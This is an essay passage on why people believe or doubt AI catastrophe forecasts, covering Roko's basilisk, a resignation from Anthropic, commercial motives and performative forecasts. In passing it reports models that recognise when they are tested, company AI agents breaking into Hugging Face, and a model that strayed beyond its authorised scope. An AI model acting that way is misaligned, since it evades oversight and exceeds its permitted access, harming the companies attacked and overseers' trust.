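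During the conference, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One speaker was pleased because he had won a bet about when this would happen. Someone who had watched a game wrote online, "NOW I'm scared."

Singler thinks anxiety also lay beneath the hope, because the speakers' utopia responded to what they disliked about the present. This is true of E, but also of anyone who wants to cure malaria, so it does little to distinguish transhumanists from other people.

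Singler's explanation of the despair is more distinctive. The anthropologist Mary Douglas explained taboos about dirt as a reaction to "matter out of place". Singler suggests that AI frightens people as "mind out of place", a mind where they do not expect one. This fits the alarmed jokes she collected from Twitter after a video showed a robot leaping over obstacles. It fits Yudkowsky less well, because he fears what a superintelligence would do, and people can fear something for what it does without seeing a mind in it, as they do with a virus.

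Singler chose her two groups because they illustrated apocalyptic thinking, so they cannot show how common it is. Without a comparison group, such as a cancer conference or a forum for AI sceptics, it is also hard to say whether either group was unusually emotional. Her silent reading of the forum shows what people posted, but not whether their fear came before or after their beliefs. The conference was mainly about suffering and human enhancement, so it is only indirect evidence about people who expect an intelligence explosion.

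### Roko's basilisk

Singler's main example of despair on LessWrong was an argument that a user called Roko posted in July 2010. The forum's own history of the affair, *Roko’s basilisk*, explains the reasoning, which begins with a puzzle about cooperation. Suppose that you play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. The copy will do whatever you do, so you should cooperate, even though your choice does not cause the copy's choice. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory of rational decision that gives this advice. Roko applied it to a person and a machine that live at different times:

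1. A person today might be able to predict how a future superintelligence would behave.
2. A superintelligence that wanted to do as much good as possible would want to have existed sooner.
3. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing anyone who had known about the risks to humanity's survival and had not given all their spare money to reducing them.
4. People who predicted this policy would have a reason to pay now, before the machine existed.
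5. The threat could only influence people who had thought about it, so they were the ones the machine would punish.

Roko concluded that nobody should build the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky had in mind. His argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just reading the argument supposedly put the reader in danger.

Most members who replied rejected the argument because, once the machine exists, punishing people cannot change what they did and would waste resources. Yudkowsky later added that a blackmailer would prefer people to believe the threat without having to carry it out. The threat also requires a victim who can predict the machine in great detail, which he thought no human could do.

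At the time, however, he called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's version but had feared that someone might fix its flaws, and that readers had nothing to gain from seeing it. He had more reason than anyone to want a good explanation, but this one does fit his original comment, in which he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. In the same comment, however, he warned that Roko might have given superintelligences more motive to do "extremely evil things", so outsiders had some reason to think he was frightened.

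There is little evidence that Roko's basilisk distressed many other people. Roko wrote in the post itself that worry about such punishment had given one person at the Singularity Institute terrible nightmares, so the post cannot have caused them. The person later told another member that the anxiety had been about this general family of ideas, not the basilisk in particular, that it had never amounted to a nervous breakdown, and that it had faded. Yudkowsky wrote of "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers but did not say how many.

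The number grew as others told the story. A few months after the ban, an anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that members believed the argument. Members could not easily correct this because the ban applied to them too. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* dates the name to early 2011 and the rise in internet searches for it to late 2012. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and reported that several users had suffered nightmares and near-breakdowns. Wikipedia at one point said that Yudkowsky had imposed the ban because some people had suffered breakdowns.

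Some versions also reversed the argument's purpose. Roko had offered a reason not to build the machine, but many readers were told it was a reason to give money to Yudkowsky's institute. The forum's own history of the episode is hardly neutral, but its complaint that the ban was the only evidence critics cited of widespread belief seems fair. Singler calls the episode a strong example of existential despair. It may be one for the few people it upset, but more than 3,000 people answered a LessWrong survey in 2016, and the episode cannot show what most of them felt.

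### Mood and judgement

In the spring of 2023, shortly before announcing that he was leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton told an interviewer that whether people expect superintelligence to be good or bad depends very much on whether they are optimists or pessimists. He said that if people were asked how likely a relative is to fall seriously ill or be hit by a car, an optimist might say 5% and a pessimist might call it certain. A mildly depressed person might say about 40%, he said, and would usually be right. He described himself as mildly depressed, "which is why I'm scared".

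Depressive realism is the idea in psychology that mildly depressed people see things more accurately. A well-known 1979 experiment seemed to support it, but a replication published in 2022 did not find the effect. Hinton's mood is therefore no reason to trust or reject his estimate.

A lasting disposition also cannot explain a change of mind. Hinton once thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but by 2023 he no longer did. If he had been mildly depressed all along, something else must have changed, most likely what language models could do. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he said he had been unable to sleep for months. This suggests that the belief came first and the fear followed, although months of bad sleep could also make a frightening belief harder to examine.

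Fisher and Severini use Hinton's remark to argue that much of the dispute about AI is not technical. They trace the disagreement over whether AI will transform society to different assumptions about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it is sensible to predict, and what course technology takes over the long run. Mood could easily sway someone's answers to these questions, but evidence bears on them too. The question about biology looks less like a matter of temperament each time a machine does something that people had thought only a brain could do.

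Yudkowsky tried to deal with mood directly in a LessWrong post on April Fool's Day 2022. He claimed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had adopted a new strategy, "death with dignity". In a comment that he and Nate Soares approved, another member explained that the title was a joke but most of the post was not. Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve the alignment problem. He asked readers to aim for a more dignified death and measure dignity by how much they improved the log odds of survival.

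The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. Measuring progress this way makes nearly hopeless work feel worthwhile, but it is a poor measure of how much good the work does, because the first increase adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival while the second adds about 17.

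A sympathetic summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, presents the post as a remedy for despair. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often stop trying. They might stay in bed, or take a well-paid job in technology and spend the money on pleasure. Yudkowsky had offered them a goal they could still reach. But one reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another member called the phrase "death with dignity" demotivating and depressing, and advised people to play as though an "out", a card that can still win a losing game, might turn up.

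These reactions count against the idea that people believe in AI catastrophe because it comforts them, since some members plainly found the belief hard to bear. It could still offer other rewards, such as a sense of purpose or the company of people who understand, and a person can be attached to a belief that makes them miserable.

It is unclear how common such misery is. In a discussion of the basilisk, one LessWrong member said that the community's own surveys were better evidence about its mental health than rumours of breakdowns. The member also thought that psychological problems were well above average there, but was unsure what the average was. Another replied that a forum about how minds work would attract people with such problems even if taking part did them good. To settle this, someone would have to survey the same people before and after they took up AI safety, and ask about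 curiosity, salary and friendship as well as fear. Without such a survey, claims that dread or money drives the field are guesses.

### A resignation as evidence

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In posts quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He said that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, but that he feared a future system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it.

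AI companies have sometimes drawn attention to the dangers of their own technology, and sceptics see this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and his actions are better evidence of his sincerity than any assurance. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with everyone's lives is unlikely to raise its value.

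Coxon's sincerity doesn't make him right, and his experience supported some of his claims better than others. He had seen that models often recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work, and he could report what his colleagues said. But nobody has worked with a superintelligence, so his experience gave him much less authority on whether one would kill everyone. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried that competition would make it cut corners later. He had revealed his colleagues' fears rather than any hidden misconduct, though the headline called him a whistleblower.

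One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, publicly confirmed part of Coxon's account. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That period runs to 2036, whereas Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030. Someone could agree with both men and still think humanity will probably survive.

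The press exaggerated this story too, though much less than it did the basilisk story. Fortune reported in its headline that Coxon had quit over what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. Fortune also reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people. Mills counted 115 million views, but one person can view a post many times.

### How a community can sustain a belief

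People who already find an idea plausible are more likely to join a group devoted to it. In a 2024 strategy update, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described its staff as people who "share a loose set of intuitions" about the challenges of building smarter-than-human AI. Staffing an institute this way is sensible, but it makes agreement among the staff weak evidence that their arguments would persuade other experts. The forum LessWrong also attracts a group unlike the general public. In the 2016 survey, the average age was 28, men outnumbered women by about five to one, and 84% of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views. These figures don't show that the forum selects people for their fear of AI.

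Resignations may also filter Anthropic's staff. If employees who object to racing leave, those who stay will find it easier to agree that the company must race. This is conjecture, but Coxon described an attitude that would fit it, in which fear of rivals keeps people working on a technology they also fear. He said his colleagues believed nobody else would act responsibly, and that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

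Groups also develop their own words. Coxon said that he had heard colleagues at Anthropic call the present "endgame" and "crunch time". Anyone who uses these phrases has already accepted that the decisive moment is near, but it is unknown whether the phrases change what people believe or only express it. Shared terms can also be a sign of learning. In a survey of AI experts by the researcher Severin Field, those least worried about catastrophe also knew the fewest basic AI safety concepts. This may be because the jargon hasn't influenced them or because they haven't encountered the arguments.

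Much of the community's thinking goes back to a few authors. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge's arguments set the pattern for later writers, including many who never called themselves Singularitarians. Roko built his basilisk largely from ideas that Yudkowsky had proposed or popularised. Relying on a few good authors is normal in any specialised subject, but it also spreads their mistakes. Newcomers can also be moved by an argument before they are able to judge it. Podcast hosts who interviewed Yudkowsky warned listeners not to continue unless they were ready for an existential crisis. One host said he was shaken and wanted to refute some of Yudkowsky's claims, which suggests that the argument had affected him before he had checked it.

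Trust in the same sources matters most when people treat the number of experts who agree as evidence. Suppose *n* experts each estimate the risk from AI with the same typical error, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r* (not the *r* used for returns to research). Their average is then as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. If *r* is 0.5, a hundred experts are worth about two independent ones, and so are a million. If *r* is 0.1, a hundred are worth about nine. The real correlation among people who work on AI is unknown, but it is surely above zero because they read the same authors and talk to one another.

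Commentators seldom make this adjustment. Rafizadeh thinks the statements by Coxon and Hubinger are significant because both men know the industry from the inside, but they had also worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments. Hubinger's reply is good independent confirmation of what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, went further the next day. He pointed out that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger, and promised a bill to pause AI development.

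A community might also reward people for taking the danger seriously. If a high estimate makes someone seem brave and a low one makes them seem naive, estimates will drift upwards. This is also conjecture, and there are pressures in the other direction. Coxon said that senior people toned down their fears for the press, and some rationalists advise one another to limit how many strange opinions they voice in public so that outsiders will listen to the important ones. A researcher could measure both pressures by asking the same people for a signed estimate and an anonymous one.

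Careers and money can make a belief hard to give up. A researcher at a safety institute who decided the danger was imaginary might need a new job and some new friends. Many effective altruists publicly pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, until they retire, to whichever organisations do the most good. The pledge does not commit them to AI safety, but those who have given to that cause for years would have to admit, if they changed their minds, that they might have wasted the money. No study has established how often these pressures keep people from changing their minds. Fear of AI can also cost people money, as it did when Coxon gave up his equity because of it.

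### Disagreement inside the community

This community produces a great deal of criticism of its own ideas, which it would discourage if it merely protected a belief. LessWrong members rejected Roko's argument within hours or days, and others publicly told Yudkowsky that his talk of dignity was bad for them. The pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, on forums that the scenario's authors read. Members also publish probability estimates that others can use to criticize them, and these estimates differ widely. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Yudkowsky's near certainty lead to very different decisions, even though both men work on the same problem and know each other's arguments.

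They sometimes admit failure as well. In late 2020 Soares wrote that the line of research his institute, MIRI, had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In its 2024 update MIRI said that it should drop any old belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong, and it has changed its strategy more than once. It has been much slower to doubt that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, and the failure of its own research made its leaders more pessimistic. That was reasonable, since a problem that defeats the people working on it is probably hard. But success would presumably have counted as progress against a real danger, so neither result would have made the institute question whether the danger existed. Evidence on that question has to come from elsewhere, such as the behaviour of new models.

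The community argues more vigorously about dates, probabilities and plans than about the premise that brought its members together. The same is true of most research fields, including many whose premises are correct.

### Sceptics and accelerationists

These mechanisms could all operate among people who dismiss the danger, too. The clearest example of repeated testimony in this subject comes from critics of LessWrong, who passed on the basilisk story. A reader who read it on RationalWiki, in *Slate*, and on Wikipedia might have counted three sources, but all three relied heavily on one deleted thread and an early guess about what it meant.

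Sceptics have their own vocabulary, authors they trust and a tone they admire. They can use words like "doomer" and "science fiction" to dismiss an argument without answering it. When LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about extinction, his calm is no more informative about the risk than Hinton's insomnia. LeCun's company also depends on his low opinion of language models, so he would lose a good deal by changing his mind. Many leading researchers shared the same mistaken view of neural networks when the sceptical panel met in 2009.

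Accelerationists are about as emotional as the people they oppose. Andreessen's claim that preventing AI from saving lives is a form of murder appeals to grief and anger, just as warnings of extinction appeal to fear. His followers are also self-selected, since few people who expect AI to kill them would join a movement to speed up its development.

Fear of AI may make sceptical groups more sceptical, because members who become afraid have a reason to leave. If a computer scientist becomes convinced of the danger and leaves her department for a safety institute, her former colleagues will agree with one another more than they did before, even though nobody has refuted her.

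## Do commercial and political interests sustain the story, and can it make itself true?

People who build, fund or criticise AI often have money, friendships and reputations at stake in the forecast. Critics on both the left and the right have concluded that self-interest sustains the story of an intelligence explosion. Even if they are right, the forecast could still be true.

### What the story is worth

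The story helps companies raise capital because the possible prize is so large. Suppose that an AI able to do all intellectual work would be worth $10 trillion to its owner. An investor who gives a company only a 1% chance of building it could still value that chance at $100 billion, before counting any income from chatbots. The story also helps with recruitment, since many engineers would rather work on the last invention that people need ever make than on advertising software. It flatters the people who tell it by implying that they are clever enough to build a machine that might end the world. If officials come to see AI as a danger like nuclear weapons, they may restrict it to a few large companies that can afford the lawyers and audits.

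Governments can benefit too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability". Officials then have an excuse to do nothing about the systems already affecting their citizens.

This argument does not require anyone to lie. Investors prefer founders who believe in the prize, and believers will work longer hours for it, so AI companies may end up with sincere leaders even if nobody set out to select for sincerity. In this form the argument is hard to refute, because proof that an executive is sincere does not count against it.

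### Accusations from opposite directions

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that fear of AI serves the largest AI companies. He borrows a comparison from economists who study reform movements. During Prohibition in the United States, devout Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink was ruining the nation's morals, while bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he writes, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, but the banks co-opted the new law and grew much larger.

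Altman gave him some grounds for suspicion. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman said in 2023 he opposed regulatory capture, in which wealthy companies design rules that only they can meet, but also recommended licences for AI systems above a certain capability. Such a threshold would exempt most start-ups, at least until one came close to catching up with OpenAI.

Andreessen is less fair to other people. He suggests that AI developers who warn about their own work are boasting, and repeats John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that "some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He also says that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found a Stanford project that had looked for benefits as well as dangers.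 By the same standard Andreessen is a bootlegger, since his firm invests in start-ups that would gain from having few rules. Fortune (2023) later reported that he repeated the bootlegger comparison on a podcast the firm sponsors.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the same companies from the left. In a 2024 paper they ask why anyone wants to build AGI, and answer with the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the welfare of people in the far future is a key moral priority). Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, traces its roots partly to eugenics, and says that it has had enormous influence in Silicon Valley since about 2015. DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, jibes in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the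 price of the promised utopia is $7 trillion, a figure it attributes to Altman. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres regard utopia and apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. On this view, even people who warn about AGI help to drive the race to build it.

The two accounts differ about what came first. Andreessen thinks greedy people exploit frightened ones, and he wants companies to build as fast as they can. Gebru and Torres think believers chose the goal and investors followed, and they want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead. Their explanation doesn't easily account for Yudkowsky, who belongs to several of the seven groups and wants a treaty to stop the race. If the same ideology leads some people to build superintelligence and others to demand a ban, something else must explain the difference.

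Critics also disagree about what the story achieves. Andreessen expects it to bring in strict rules that favour large companies, whereas the AI Now Institute thinks it helps governments to avoid acting. Both could happen in different countries. But if regulation and inaction both count as proof of self-interest, the theory cannot be tested.

### Cases that fit badly

Some people discussed runaway AI long before there was an industry to profit from it. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) notes that von Neumann considered and rejected the idea in the mid-1940s, and that Good developed it two decades later. Grba thinks such speculation now supports the technology industry's ambitions. Commercial interest may have helped the idea spread, but it cannot explain where the idea came from.

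Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, identifies a different interest that predates the boom. She argues that transhumanists used talk of risk as "inoculation", admitting their project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues that they would win more support if they concentrated on making new technologies safe and fair. That year the Singularity Institute, which had nothing to sell but still needed money, asked potential donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" However, its appeal presented the singularity as a remedy for human problems, not a danger. Yudkowsky was also already worried about unfriendly AI by 2001, so Hughes's advice cannot have caused that worry, though it may have helped others to adopt it.

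Employees who give up money also fit poorly with the commercial explanation. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He told *The New York Times* that he was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take the equity back. Such people may gain attention and a new career, but few would give up that much money for either.

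Companies have also given up money by holding back their models, which they would not normally do if they were only pretending that the models were dangerous. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported in August 2026. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters summarised.

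OpenAI might pause briefly for the publicity. Critics accused it of seeking publicity in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model much weaker than its 2026 systems, and then released it nine months later. In 2026 OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to pause, since a company whose software has attacked another company can expect lawsuits. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI thought its current systems might misbehave, but little evidence of whether its leaders expect an intelligence explosion.

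SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, also gives Andreessen only partial support. It applied to models that were very expensive to train, so it would have burdened the largest companies most. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If both companies were bootleggers, seeking regulation for profit, they disagreed about which rules would be profitable.

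### Telling sincerity from strategy

Private statements are better evidence of belief than public ones, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of its founders' private emails public. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that the company existed to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that he feared the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control. The fear seems genuine, since he was not writing for investors or journalists. But the founders were bargaining over who would run the company, so the email is also evidence of a struggle for power.

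Another test is whether a company's fears change with its market position. On 5 June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development of the most advanced AI. It was then ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times suggested that any market leader would want its rivals to stop catching up, but thought the company's leaders seemed sincere because they had worried about uncontrolled AI for years. Supporting a pause while Anthropic was behind would be stronger evidence of sincerity, since the pause would then leave it in second place. A researcher could also record how companies respond to proposed rules that would cost them more than they would cost their rivals.

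Such evidence would seldom show that a person had only one motive. A surgeon who recommends an operation may believe the patient needs it and also need the fee. An executive can sincerely believe that superintelligence is dangerous and that the world will be safer if his own company builds it first. The second belief deserves closer examination because it allows him to keep building it.

### Transformationalists and sceptics

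Fisher and Severini look for the source of the dispute in people's assumptions about history rather than in their motives. They call people who think that AGI is coming and will transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider this inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Bostrom took the weak position in 2009, when he said the outcome depended on whether technological trends continued and whether superintelligence was feasible.

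Sceptics doubt that AI will have such an effect. Weak sceptics are willing to forecast technology over long periods but expect different curves. Strong sceptics, such as Margaret Boden, who sat on the 2009 panel, think such forecasts are impossible or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu comes close to strong scepticism, because he refuses to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

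Fisher and Severini argue that three questions divide these people, and that science cannot prove any of the answers:

1. **Can there be intelligence outside biology, and could we recognise it?** The philosopher John Searle denied that a computer could understand anything merely by running a program. If intelligence requires a living brain, "artificial intelligence" is a contradiction in terms. But Good's argument needs only a machine that can design better machines, whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent.
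2. **How far ahead can anyone forecast technology?** Kurzweil sees exponential growth where the forecaster Theodore Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves look much alike until the levelling begins. Modis once expected internet use to stabilise at about 72%, but roughly 92% of Americans now use it.
3. **Will new ideas outpace new obstacles?** If they do, progress accelerates. If obstacles grow faster, progress stagnates, and if the two keep pace, it remains steady.

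Putting the last question beyond science is too pessimistic. Chan and colleagues' *r* measures much the same thing for AI research, though the measurements are poor. Fisher and Severini themselves cite a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research yields, halves about every 13 years. Fisher and Severini treat this as evidence against the transformationalists, who would expect productivity to double. But if the amount of research doubles in the same 13 years, progress continues at its old rate, and automated researchers might increase the amount much faster than that. Falling productivity therefore makes an explosion harder but does not rule it out.

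Fisher and Severini are more convincing about how confidence passes from one group to another. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. Only 31% of the people approached for the more recent survey replied, and about 68% of those who did came from conferences run by the researchers who ran the survey. If many of these experts had come to expect AGI because of Vinge and Kurzweil, Bostrom's cautious probabilities partly reflected the claims he had rejected.

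### How belief in a prize creates a race

The belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will win almost everything can produce what looks like evidence for it. Suppose the directors of one company hold this belief and borrow heavily to build data centres. A rival's directors see the spending, suspect that the first company knows something, and build data centres of their own. A government worries about falling behind and helps to pay for more. Journalists then report that two companies and a government are all betting on superintelligence, which sounds like three independent judgements, though all three may be based on the first company's guess.

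Fisher and Severini credit Vinge with noticing this competitive pressure. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

A race can only help bring about what is physically possible. In the 1940s, fear of a German atomic bomb led the Allies to build one, although the Germans never came close. The Allied bomb worked because the physics allowed it. In earlier centuries, European princes competed to employ alchemists, but no alchemist turned lead into gold. Companies' spending on AI shows how much they expect from it, but judging which of these races the AI race resembles requires looking at what the systems can do.

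### How a forecast changes what it describes

Performativity is the power of a description or forecast to change the thing it describes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, illustrates it with an example from the sociologist Robert Merton, in which customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. For a forecast to have this effect, people must believe it, act differently because of it, and be able to affect the outcome. People can't change the weather by reacting to a forecast, but they can often change how a technology develops. Chip companies, for example, planned their research to keep up with Moore's law because they expected their competitors to do the same, which helped to keep the law true.

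Belief in an intelligence explosion can therefore make one more likely or less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI can automate its own research once companies have 16 times today's computing power, which takes four doublings. If nobody paid attention to forecasts, computing power would double every two years and automation would arrive in eight years.

Now a forecaster announces that it will arrive in four years, and investors believe her:

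1. They put more money into AI companies.
2. The companies buy more chips and build more data centres.
3. Computing power doubles every year.
4. Automation arrives after four years, as she predicted.

Her forecast came true only because people believed it. In practice the chain could break at any step. Chip factories might be unable to keep up with orders, or the companies might need their new data centres for other work. According to an article in Hindustan Times, Helen Toner, a co-author of CSET's report on automated AI research, says that companies have to divide their limited capacity between paying customers, training and open-ended research. A very popular chatbot could therefore slow research, at least for a while. If automation also required an idea that more computing could not supply, investors might lose patience and withdraw. Something similar happened in Britain in the 1970s,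 when the government cut funding for AI after a report found that researchers had promised too much.

The same forecast might alarm voters instead:

1. They demand that the government do something.
2. Parliament requires companies to obtain approval for large training runs and limits how much computing power they may use.
3. Computing power doubles only every four years.
4. Automation arrives after 16 years, and the forecaster looks foolish for 12 of them.

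A warning may also fail to bring about regulation, as when California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. If regulation does follow and the predicted explosion doesn't happen, the forecaster's critics will say she was wrong, and she will reply that her warning worked, as Jonah's did at Nineveh. An uneventful date doesn't show who is right. Programmers spent years correcting software that might have failed on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong that day, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. A forecaster can reduce the problem by saying beforehand what she expects if nobody intervenes. Readers can then check whether governments did intervene and whether computing power grew more slowly afterwards.

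A warning about AI can encourage people to build it, even if the person giving the warning wants the opposite. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind to get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this because Yudkowsky wanted him to stop, but the claim is plausible. Musk and Altman both praised *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI might destroy humanity, and within about 18 months of its publication they had helped to found OpenAI.

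### A social singularity?

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the extreme case, a sudden break in social life caused solely by people's expectation of a technological singularity. They act as if the technological singularity had already begun or were inevitable, and their reaction is strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. Ordinary protests and regulatory delays would not count. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence. The conflict might or might not prevent the technological singularity.

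He proposes the idea as a correction to scenarios in which people gradually and passively lose control of society to AI. The correction is useful because people have often resisted machines that threatened their livelihoods. But not all of his examples show people acting on an expectation. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, were attacking machines already in use. Marx is a better example, because his followers organised to bring about a revolution he had predicted.

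The idea is hard to test as it stands. Jedlička recognises a social singularity by its effects, so nobody could identify one until it had already redirected AI. The idea also fits almost any later course of events, since AI might stop or carry on. He concedes that it is hard to predict when such an upheaval would happen and what form it would take, that the social processes behind it might take years or decades, and that he has not said when each of them becomes decisive.

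Someone could make the idea testable by choosing a country, a deadline and a threshold. For example, a social singularity might require a law that halves the growth of computing power for AI training, passed before any system can do AI research without people. Showing that expectation caused the law would be harder, because in 2026 the public was reacting to the Hugging Face break-in and to worries about jobs as well as to forecasts of superintelligence. Comparing countries might separate these causes. If two countries used AI to a similar extent and had suffered similar accidents, but only the one whose citizens expected superintelligence passed such a law, expectation would be the more likely cause.

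## Do stories change what people believe about AI's future?

Both admirers and critics of the singularity story tend to assume that people get their expectations about AI from stories. Psychologists have studied persuasive stories for decades, but few of their experiments have used texts about AI. Those few mostly asked participants about extinction, loss of control or how much researchers should worry, not about whether AI could start improving itself at a runaway pace.

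### Absorption and counter-argument

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story that takes up a reader's attention, imagination and feelings at once. *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* credits the theory of transportation to the psychologist Richard Gerrig, and Melanie Green and Timothy Brock later tested it. A reader who wants to know whether the heroine escapes has less attention to spare for asking whether each premise is true, and less reason to stop and ask, than a reader working through an argument.

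According to *Does the Story Matter?* (2025), theorists expect absorption in a story and identification with its characters to make people less likely to argue against ideas they would normally dispute. Some theorists hold that nobody can be absorbed and argue back at the same time. If they are right, a gripping story about an AI that redesigns itself could keep readers from noticing the missing premise in Good's argument.

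Experimenters usually measure absorption with a questionnaire after the story. Green and Brock wrote one and found that highly absorbed readers were more likely to adopt the story's values, according to *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience*. But existing beliefs may also affect absorption, since someone who already thinks machines are dangerous may find a story about dangerous machines more absorbing. To avoid this problem, *Empowering Stories* gave people a good or a bad review of the story before they read it. Through its effect on absorption, the good review strengthened readers' belief in their control over their own lives by an estimated 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.58, so the true effect could be negligible or substantial.

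Other results are mixed. *An Experimental Test of the Persuasive Effect of Source Similarity*, a study of health blogs, describes earlier comparisons between stories and other texts as equivocal, and *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that fiction about conspiracies did not persuade its audience. *ARGUS* (2026), however, reports that among 963,253 comments from online arguments, those containing a story had 86% higher odds of changing the other person's mind, after adjusting for length and differences between authors. If 2% of comments without a story succeed, about 3.7% of comments with one would. But the study did not assign stories at random, and people with a relevant experience to recount may also know more about the subject.

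### Making a distant risk feel close

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments on personal stories, one about science funding with 1,007 participants and one about cyberattacks on satellites with 894. Neither experiment was about AI.

The As-If Machine is a writing program built on a language model. It asks about a person's circumstances, begins a story about their life, and suggests short continuations that they can accept or reject while writing. In the first experiment, people spent about six minutes on a story in which they had to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In the second, they imagined how an attack on satellites would disrupt their day. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject. Another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

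Afterwards the participants rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and answered questions about policy. The table gives the program's effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Against the expert's story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
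| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the expert's story. The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed attitudes to satellite policy much more than attitudes to science funding.

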